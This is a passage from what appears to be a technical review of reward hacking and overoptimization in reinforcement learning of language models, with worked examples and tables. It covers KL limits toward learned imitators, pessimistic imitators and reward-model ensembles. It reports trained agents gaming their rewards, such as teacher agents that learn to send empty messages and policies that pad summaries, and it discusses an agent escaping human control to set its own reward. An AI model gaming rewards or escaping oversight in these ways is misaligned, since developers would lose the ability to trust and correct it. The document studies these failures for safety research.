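Rare exploits are harder to measure. If n samples contain no exploit, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After a thousand clean samples, the rate could therefore be 0.3 percent, which would become 31 percent with an advantage of 5 points and β = 1. Confirming that the rate is at most 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 clean samples.

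An average rate can mislead as well, because the odds formula applies to each prompt separately. If the reference policy exploits 1 percent of the time on every prompt, the agent's rate rises to 60 percent. If it always exploits on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, the average is also 1 percent, but the agent's rate does not rise.

Even an accurate measurement of the initial exploit rate does not determine how soon exploits will make up half of a model's answers. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when exploits reached at least that share. Some models with a higher initial rate took longer to get there. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem all affected the timing.

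Sampling may explain part of this, because training can't reinforce an exploit until the model has produced it. Their runs used about 257 answers per step on average, so an exploit that appears in 1 percent of answers would turn up two or three times per step, while one that appears in 0.001 percent would turn up only once in about 390 steps.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that starts from the initial exploit rates and learns from earlier runs how exploits spread between problems. Fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted the median takeover time for a 4-billion-parameter model with a typical error of 11 percent. Estimating that time from five runs of the larger model gave an error of 24 percent. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that almost doubled the training time before exploits took over. The method requires earlier runs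 in the same environment and a detector for the exploits.

When designers can't find a clean reference policy, they can add information about correctness during training. Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace every digit in a sequence, but the checker tested only the last two. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent exploits and 40 percent rejected answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

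They then audited some or all of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust each update. The adjustment makes the audited exploits less likely, after removing any part that would slow the growth of the checker's reward. Accuracy reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter. Their guarantee assumes that the audits cover every exploit the model produces, so it does not apply to the result with partial auditing.

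## When the reference policy is a learned imitation

A KL limit can fail even when the trusted behavior is free of exploits. Designers often trust human behavior, but they can't calculate the probability that a person would take a given action, so they train a model to predict what people do and use it as the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent can stay close to such an imitator and still act in ways no human would.

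### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Their simplest example amounts to a biased coin. Suppose a human never chooses heads, the imitator chooses heads 1 percent of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

- KL(human‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats
- KL(agent‖imitator) = 0
- KL(agent‖human) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the human never does.

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third in KL and still be far from each other.

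The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters because training on human data minimizes KL(human‖imitator), which averages over what humans do. If the imitator gives a total probability of ε to actions no human would take, this KL rises by only about ε nats. An agent that takes only those actions can have a KL as low as ln(1/ε) from the imitator. The two figures are 0.01 and 4.6 nats when ε is 1 percent, and 0.000001 and 13.8 nats when it is one in a million. Training on human data therefore does little to remove these small errors, while an agent allowed a KL of 10 or 20 nats can base its whole policy on them. Using total variation instead would not help, since capping it fails even when the imitator copies the human perfectly.

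### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

Better statistics would not remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues studied an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. The method considers every program that could be producing the data and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ. After each human action, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that action, then rescales all the weights. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

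The description length K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it. A million zeros have a short description, while a million coin tosses almost always need about a million bits.

The theorem concerns an unprecedented event, meaning one that has never happened in the agent's history. An example from the paper is the first time that the next action would probably send an email to the White House. The proof has five steps:

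1. Take any program in the mixture and write a twin that behaves identically until the event happens, then acts to maximize the proxy reward.
2. The twin is longer by Δ = K(event) + K(proxy reward) + K(target) + a constant. It doesn't have to contain a winning strategy, only instructions to search for one.
3. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Because the event has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, and no amount of data has changed this ratio.
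4. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator thus gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it.
5. The KL divergence of the reward maximizer from the imitator is then at most Δ ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats.

The published theorem divides by the logarithm of 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true.

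The proof doesn't depend on how safely the humans behaved or how long the task continues after the event. The KL divergence stays bounded because the imitator treats the agent's actions as evidence of how humans behave. Suppose the twins hold a thousandth of the weight, and all the other programs give each of the maximizer's actions a probability of 50 percent. The first action adds about 0.69 nats. Each action doubles the twins' weight relative to the rest, so they hold about half of the total weight after 10 actions and 99.9 percent after 20. By then the imitator predicts that a human would maximize the reward, so further maximizing adds almost nothing. The total divergence never exceeds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the imitator had kept giving each action 50 percent, a thousand actions would have added 693 nats.

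The target in step 2, which determines when the search stops, is a return just below the best achievable one, multiplied by the probability that the imitator gives to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues find the target's description length hard to interpret, but a rough estimate is possible. If the history has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), rounding the product down to a power of two leaves only the exponent to describe. That takes about 30 bits and still guarantees at least half of the best return. Each additional bit roughly halves the shortfall.

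Cohen and colleagues describe the constant Δ as small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even if Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime budget of 10 nats is unsafe. The theorem is more troubling for a fixed allowance per action, because 0.01 nats per action adds up to 693 nats after about 69,000 actions.

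The concern is an agent that can keep its reward near the maximum only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. If the budget exceeds the bound, the best policy within the budget must earn nearly the maximum and is therefore dangerous. If the task isn't urgent, the agent could even imitate humans, without using any of the budget, until a suitable event occurs. This argument assumes that the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy, since the theorem proves only that the policy exists within the budget, not that training would reach it.

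### Why more data barely raises the safe budget

The number of human actions in the training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters mainly because simple events gradually stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month. The later event takes only slightly longer to describe.

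"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that, as the history lengthens, the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the history reaches step T", whose description is about as long as that of the number T. However large the dataset, some larger T has a short description.

Powers of two are such numbers, and the next one always arrives by the time the history doubles in length. The problem can therefore arise within a realistic lifetime, rather than so far beyond it that the result would be harmless in practice. After a trillion steps the next power of two is 2⁴⁰, and describing the exponent 40 takes about 10 bits. After a trillion trillion steps it is 2⁸⁰, whose exponent takes about 12 bits, so a trillionfold increase in data adds about 2 bits to this term. By the estimate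 above, the target's description can also grow, but only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A thousand times more data would add around 10 bits, or 7 nats.

Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real systems show the same weakness by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. A separate model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

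They first tried an ordinary penalty on each token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a hard KL budget into the agent. At each token, the network chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that amount.

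Three runs had a budget of 20 nats per episode, and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent earned much less reward than the others and seemed under-optimized. Discarding it is defensible in a study of strong optimization, but it leaves only six runs, all in one small environment.

The agents with a 20-nat limit learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the sentiment model gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agents could collect many of these rewards in one episode, and they switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A 10-nat limit was too small for the agents to change the spacing or silence the student every time, but they used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

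As in the theorem, the agents used much of their budget early, in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral continued the pattern of silence largely by itself.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first-named teacher, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
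|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

To compare conversation lengths, they retrained agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budget. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats but rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the agents switched to silence.

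With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does only once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from the human data than from Mixtral. But they did not examine the training data, so this is a guess. If such transcripts were more common than they think, a perfect imitation of the data would have allowed the same result.

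The experiment also leaves one premise of the theorem untested. In the theorem, the dangerous policy has a short description because "maximize the reward" is a short instruction. Silence, by contrast, is simple in itself and happens to earn a high reward in this environment. The results support the claim that reinforcement learning can, with little divergence from an imitator, produce simple behavior that people would not show. They do not show that an imitator gives appreciable probability to reward maximization as such.

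### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. Their design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), in which the imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of every action. It ranks the candidate models of the human by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number fixed in advance. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human to choose.

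Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models of a human driver remain plausible at an unfamiliar junction.

| | Weight | Brake | Turn | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Second model | 30% | 50% | 45% | 5% | – |
| Third model | 20% | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | – | 62% | 34.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

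An agent could always accelerate within a KL budget of 3.4 nats if its reference policy were the ordinary imitator. Using the pessimistic imitator instead prevents the agent from accelerating under any finite budget, because one plausible model assigns accelerating zero probability.

The guarantee follows almost immediately. As long as the true model of the human is among those the imitator keeps, the minimum can't exceed the human's own probability for any action. A smaller reference probability means a larger log-ratio, so for every policy

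KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖human)

Any budget measured from the imitation restricts the agent at least as much as the same budget measured from the human. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. With a starting weight of one in a million and δ at 1 percent, α must be below one in a hundred million.

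If the human does something dangerous once in a million times, the guarantee is still weak, as an ordinary KL constraint toward that human would be. It is strongest for actions the human would never take, which the imitator rules out completely. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of requesting help have a finite expected sum over all time, so requests become rarer. They can still continue forever. For example, a request probability that falls as 1/√t would satisfy the theorem and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

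In a toy example, their imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's three demanding clients, using about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem's guarantee is far looser, since with equal starting weights it limits the sum of cubes in this example only to about 10⁵⁰.

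The method has serious practical drawbacks. Nobody knows how to compute it for realistic models, and the guarantee requires one of the candidate models to match the human exactly. Designers must also estimate that model's starting weight to choose α, and keep people available to answer requests. The imitator's candidate models could disagree so much that it gives almost no action any probability, in which case the agent would have to be allowed to do nothing.

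Regularizing to a pessimistic imitator may also block useful behavior. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that predicting normal behavior in new situations is not obviously harder than predicting reward there. Someone replied that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if it took steps they would never have considered. At such a step, the pessimistic imitator would ask for help, and the human might not know the answer. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and hope for performance safely above human level, though not the best that reinforcement learning could achieve.

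### Whether neural networks share the fault

Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so no real model carries it out. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They answer that the method formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and that its failure should worry anyone who builds increasingly careful predictors.

Researchers disagree about how closely neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defends the comparison, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it. Supporters point to experiments in which networks favor simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical analysis, notes that one such study measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding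 repeated patterns. Any practical predictor must rely on some computable measure like this, and the analysis recommends studying the assumptions built into each one.

The choice of complexity measure affects the theorem's most important premise. A policy that searches for the highest reward has a short program, but its actions may contain no repeated pattern, so a compression measure would rate it as complex. A network biased toward repetition would therefore allow for silence but not necessarily for reward maximization. The teacher experiment can't show whether a network favors short programs or repetition, because a teacher who keeps sending blank lines is simple by both measures.

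### Attempts at a practical version

The obvious approximation is to train several imitators and take the lowest probability any of them gives an action. Cohen and colleagues call an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but where catastrophes are possible, they hesitate to endorse it without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses about the human. Another difficulty is that a trained network already spreads its probability across such hypotheses. If every network gives an inhuman action a probability of 1 percent, the minimum is also 1 percent, whereas a model based on a single hypothesis might rule the action out.

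*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a similar method for combining trained models. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely that answer is under the other models. If it accepts no answer in R tries, it abstains. With R = 1, the strictest version, it returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, as the pessimistic imitator does. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times that of the safest model, even if nobody knows which model is safest.

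In a small test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, a milder version never returned a compromised image for 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 percent of them when allowed one try and on none when allowed four. Long texts are harder. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between models can shrink exponentially with length. The pessimistic imitator has a similar problem if it works token by token. With a 1 percent chance of asking for help at each token, it would finish a 1,000-token answer unaided about once in 23,000 attempts. Kalai and colleagues' method also filters the answers of existing models and doesn't train an agent against the result.

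Other work applies the same pessimism to something other than imitation. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that maximizes its worst-case reward over plausible world models and sometimes defers to a mentor. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses cautious but plausible hypotheses to bound the risk of harm, and leaves practical safeguards as an open problem.

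*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the imitator's fault as a safeguard. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers rewards as low as −L possible. In a new situation, it can't rule out simple surprises, including that the lowest reward will follow. When its expected return falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving the lowest reward forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

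With a large enough L, the agent's own optimization provably never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. The agent maximizes reward at almost all other times, and learns to perform at least about as well as its best mentor.

This agent isn't computable either. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing training methods could approximate it, but they have not tested the design in experiments. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) has trained a form of pessimism into a reward model. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can rule out achievements beyond the mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the same restriction, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

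## Reward-model ensembles

Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator gives low probability to actions on which plausible models of a human differ. A reward-model ensemble applies the same idea to the proxy reward. Designers train several reward models, score every answer with each, and lower the combined score where the individual scores diverge. Unlike a KL penalty, which limits how far the agent moves from the reference policy whether or not the reward is right, an ensemble is meant to detect where the reward is wrong.

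### Why separately trained models disagree

Preference data determine a reward model's scores only for answers similar to those in the data. For other answers, the scores depend on details of training that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well but score unfamiliar answers differently.

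Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) measured how much reward models differ when they are trained with different random seeds. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task's data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

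The models are almost interchangeable by that test, but they often gave the top score to different summaries in a set of 16. Two models with the same pretraining ranked the same summary first 57 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for two models with different pretraining.

Part of the apparent gain from picking the best summary was also specific to the reward model that picked it. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.21 points above an average summary under that model, 1.96 under reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 under reward models with different pretraining. The reward models disagreed even more after reinforcement learning, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

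### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule for combining the members' scores takes their mean. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so a single low score gives the response a low combined score. A third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies the three rules to invented scores for three responses, with the variance multiplied by 0.5.

| Response | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
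|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| B | 5.0, 0.5, 4.5 | 3.33 | 0.5 | 4.06 | 1.31 |
| C | 5.0, 4.8, 5.1 | 4.97 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 4.96 |

Suppose A is a sound answer and B is an exploit that only the second of the three models scores low. The mean ranks B above A because two high scores outweigh one low one. The minimum ranks A above B, as does the variance penalty at any weight above 0.33. Suppose C is an exploit that all three models overrate. Every rule ranks C first, and the variance penalty barely lowers its score because the models agree.

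Combining reward models' scores makes sense only if the scores are comparable. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so it could add 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt without fitting the data any worse. That model would then never supply the ensemble's minimum score for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

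Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An imaginary adversary may shift probability among the members' scores to lower the expected reward, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original probabilities. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

combined score = −β ln( average of exp(−score/β) )

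The derivation is the same as the earlier one for π*, but with the sign of the reward reversed. When β is very large, the probabilities stay almost unchanged and the formula gives approximately the mean score. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest score, so the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

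For response B at β = 1, the adversary puts 97 percent of the probability on the second model, and the combined score is 1.57. The corresponding variance penalty, with a weight of 0.5, gives 1.31. At β = 0.5, the combined score is 1.05 and the variance penalty gives −0.72. The variance penalty can therefore score a response lower than any model in the ensemble does, which the adversary's formula never does.

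Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the shape of the score distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 percent with five members and normally distributed scores, and reducing that to 20 percent would take 51 members.

For simplicity, the adversary has the same β as the KL penalty on the policy, although the two need not be equal. Setting them equal would give extreme results in practice. A KL coefficient of 0.01, which worked well in the experiment described next, would imply a weight of 50 on the variance, a hundred times the weight in the table.

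### The founding experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models. As in Gao's experiment, a gold model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgment. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data but with different random seeds. Human labelers often disagree about a quarter of the time, so the researchers also ran the experiment with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

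The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles ended with gold scores up to about 30 percent higher than single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization in this range, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

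Overoptimization was harder to stop with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was significantly lower.

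Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed about the policy's answers. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when it trained with a variance penalty at a weight of 0.1. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy toward answers like B. Using four members instead of three improved results noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. The two cautious rules still beat a single model when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

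Two features of the experiment favor ensembles. In the main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL coefficient that produced its best final gold score, a score designers couldn't know in practice. The experiment also flipped labels at random, which left no pattern in the errors for all five models to learn, whereas human labelers can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

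### Different pretraining, different errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of a gold model and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles whose five members differed in pretraining seed with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning seed. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model.

The choice of reward models in an ensemble affected results more than the rule for combining their scores. Choosing the best of 64 summaries with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model produced a summary that beat the starting model's 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of several such models raised this to 87.3 percent when they had different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0 percent when they had different pretraining seeds. Using the minimum score instead of the mean did slightly worse, at 88.3 percent with different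 pretraining seeds, and beat the mean only in some tests with smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did, and the differences were larger. The table shows the judge's scores for summarization policies trained on the mean with the two weakest KL penalties.

| Parameters per reward model | KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
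|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With 770 million parameters, weakening the penalty caused overoptimization, meaning a lower score, for single models and for ensembles with shared pretraining, but it raised the score for ensembles with different pretraining. With 220 million parameters, it lowered the score for all three. With 3 billion, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

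These scores may be too favorable, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Evaluation with a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles do not correct errors that all their members share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in practice. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, about half were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Policies trained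 against individual members showed the same patterns.

Reward models in an ensemble can still agree far from their training data, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and three reward models learn to add 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 points per extra 100 characters. For a summary that is 500 characters too long, the scores rise by 5.0, 5.5 and 4.5. The mean rises by 5 points, and a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 subtracts only 0.08. The penalized score keeps rising until the summary is 15,000 characters too long, and the lowest of the three scores rises without limit.

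Adding members to the ensemble wouldn't correct the preference for longer responses, because the data support that preference and every member learns it. The error comes from extrapolating it to responses longer than those people saw. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes the policy into those distant regions.

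### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of five reward models takes five training runs, and all five models must be kept in memory and score every answer during reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues argue that this takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger reward model, since the members can all start from one existing model. That argument doesn't apply to Eisenstein's better ensembles, which need a separate pretraining run for each member.

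An ensemble can use fewer resources if its members share a single network and each has only its own final layer or a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on reward-model design, cites a comparison in which adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate final layers. *UMM-RM* also describes a method that averages the parameters of several trained reward models into one. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single model and can be more reliable on unfamiliar answers, but, as Hahami and colleagues point out, averaging loses the information about how the models disagree.

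Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object that adapters save memory but still take a lot of training, and that each adapter must still score every answer. They estimate uncertainty from one reward model instead. The model's last layer turns each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding e, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The uncertainty of the reward is

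U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

where M is the sum of the products e eᵀ over all answers in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the overall scale. U is small for embeddings that point in directions common in the data and large for rare ones.

Suppose the embedding has two features and M is diagonal, with entries 1,000 and 10. An answer that uses only the first feature, at strength 1, has an uncertainty of b/√1,000, or about 0.03b. An answer that uses only the second, at the same strength, has an uncertainty of b/√10, or about 0.32b, which is ten times as large.

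Once M⁻¹ is known, the computation per answer grows with the square of the embedding's length. An embedding of 4,096 numbers requires about 17 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the reward model uses to process the answer.

The bound behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network and covers only uncertainty about the final weights. If the embedding represents an exploit and a good answer in the same way, U can't separate them. Eisenstein and colleagues make a similar objection to such methods in general. The length example also remains a problem. Doubling a feature doubles both its contribution to the reward and its uncertainty, so if exaggerating the feature gives a small net gain, exaggerating it more gives a larger one.

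Zhang and colleagues also propose a method, AdvPO, that looks for the one set of reward-model weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Penalizing each answer separately amounts to assuming the worst about every answer at once, even when those assumptions contradict one another. Suppose the weight on some feature could be +1 or −1, and the policy gives two answers equally often, one with the feature at +1 and the other at −1. Separate penalties take a point from each answer. But any single weight that lowers one answer's reward raises the other's equally, so the policy's average reward does not depend on the weight. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO improved policies more than per-answer penalties did, on dialogue and summarization tasks with human-assisted evaluation.

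### Recent comparisons

Later work has used ensembles mostly as a baseline to beat. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also work with a single reward model. Their training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Serious damage occurs when the reward model puts a bad answer on the wrong side of that average. They therefore calculate how far the weights of the final layer would have to move to put the answer on the other side:

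radius = distance of the answer's score from the average / distance of its embedding from the average embedding

Answers with a small radius count for less in the update. Suppose two answers score 1 point and 0.25 points above average, and both embeddings lie at a distance of 10. Their radii are 0.1 and 0.025. To guard against changes of up to 0.02, the method multiplies the first answer's update by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2.

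In tests with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, this method had the highest win rate under a gold model in most settings, ahead of a variance-penalized ensemble and AdvPO. It is also weak against exploits like C, because an answer that scores far above the average usually keeps most of its weight.

Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their RLHF test. The policy trained with it had the highest proxy reward of all the methods, but gained only 0.15 points of true reward over the reference policy, compared with 0.54 for ORPO. They conclude that ensembles alone are not enough.

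However, the test used about the weakest kind of ensemble. Its five members all started from the same pretrained model, Pythia-70M, with different fine-tuning seeds, and the researchers averaged their scores. In the earlier experiments, averaging failed with noisy labels, and ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model brought the smaller gain. The result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles with different pretraining or a more cautious combination rule.

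### Tasks with many steps

When a whole answer counts as one action, a pessimistic estimate of its score accounts for every possible error in the reward. In a task with multiple steps, the estimate must also account for states missing from the training data.

Separately trained reward models may still agree in states the reference policy never visits. Suppose designers of the tomato garden train five reward models on the behavior of a reference policy that never enters the sprinkler. All five learn to count plants that look watered, so all five give the sprinkler the highest score. The minimum of their scores is as high as the mean, and the variance is near zero. Liu's max-min method instead allows the reward to be arbitrarily low in states the reference policy never visits.

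Combining the members' scores at each step can also give a different result from combining their totals over the whole task. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 100 steps, so the per-step variances add up to 1. If each member differs from the ensemble mean by the same amount at every step, the totals have a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, so penalties based on the per-step variances greatly understate the uncertainty. Taking the minimum at each step can be too cautious. If one model scores two steps 1 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 1, the minimums add up to 0, although both models give a total of 1.

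*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) avoids the step-by-step problem with an ensemble of value estimates. Each member predicts the total future reward of an action, so uncertainty about a later state can lower the estimate for the action that leads to it. The method gives less weight to an action when the members disagree about its value or when annotators, simulated in these experiments, give it different rewards. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in gridworlds and in simulated walking and hopping tasks.

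The method depends on Singha's stated assumption that the proxy's error is larger where uncertainty is higher. An exploit can violate this assumption. The sprinkler gives the same high proxy reward on every visit, so once the agent has been there often, the value estimates will converge on a high value. From then on, only disagreement among the annotators could reveal the problem.

### Why ensembles and a reference penalty work better together

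A KL penalty penalizes a good change and an exploit equally if they are equally far from the reference policy, while an ensemble can lower only the exploit's reward. By the earlier formula for relative odds, an exploit with a reference probability of 0.1 percent and an advantage of 5 points rises to a probability of 13 percent at β = 1. If disagreement among the reward models cuts the advantage to 1 point, the probability rises to only 0.27 percent. If all the models share the error, the advantage stays at 5 points and only the KL penalty limits the exploit.

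An ensemble can allow a weaker KL penalty. In Eisenstein's experiment with a helpful assistant and the smallest reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the judge's score from 1.43 to 1.03 with a single reward model, but raised it from 1.51 to 1.75 with an ensemble of models with different pretraining seeds. Halving the coefficient again, to 0.025, lowered the ensemble's score to 1.22, so the ensemble still needed a penalty.

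The penalty also makes the ensemble more useful by keeping the policy nearer to answers on which the reward models' disagreement is informative. This works only if the reference policy's answers resemble the reward models' training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues warn that they often don't. The answers in their assistant data came from a different, 52-billion-parameter model, so a policy could stay close to its reference and still produce answers unlike those the reward models were trained on.

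## Stopping optimization early

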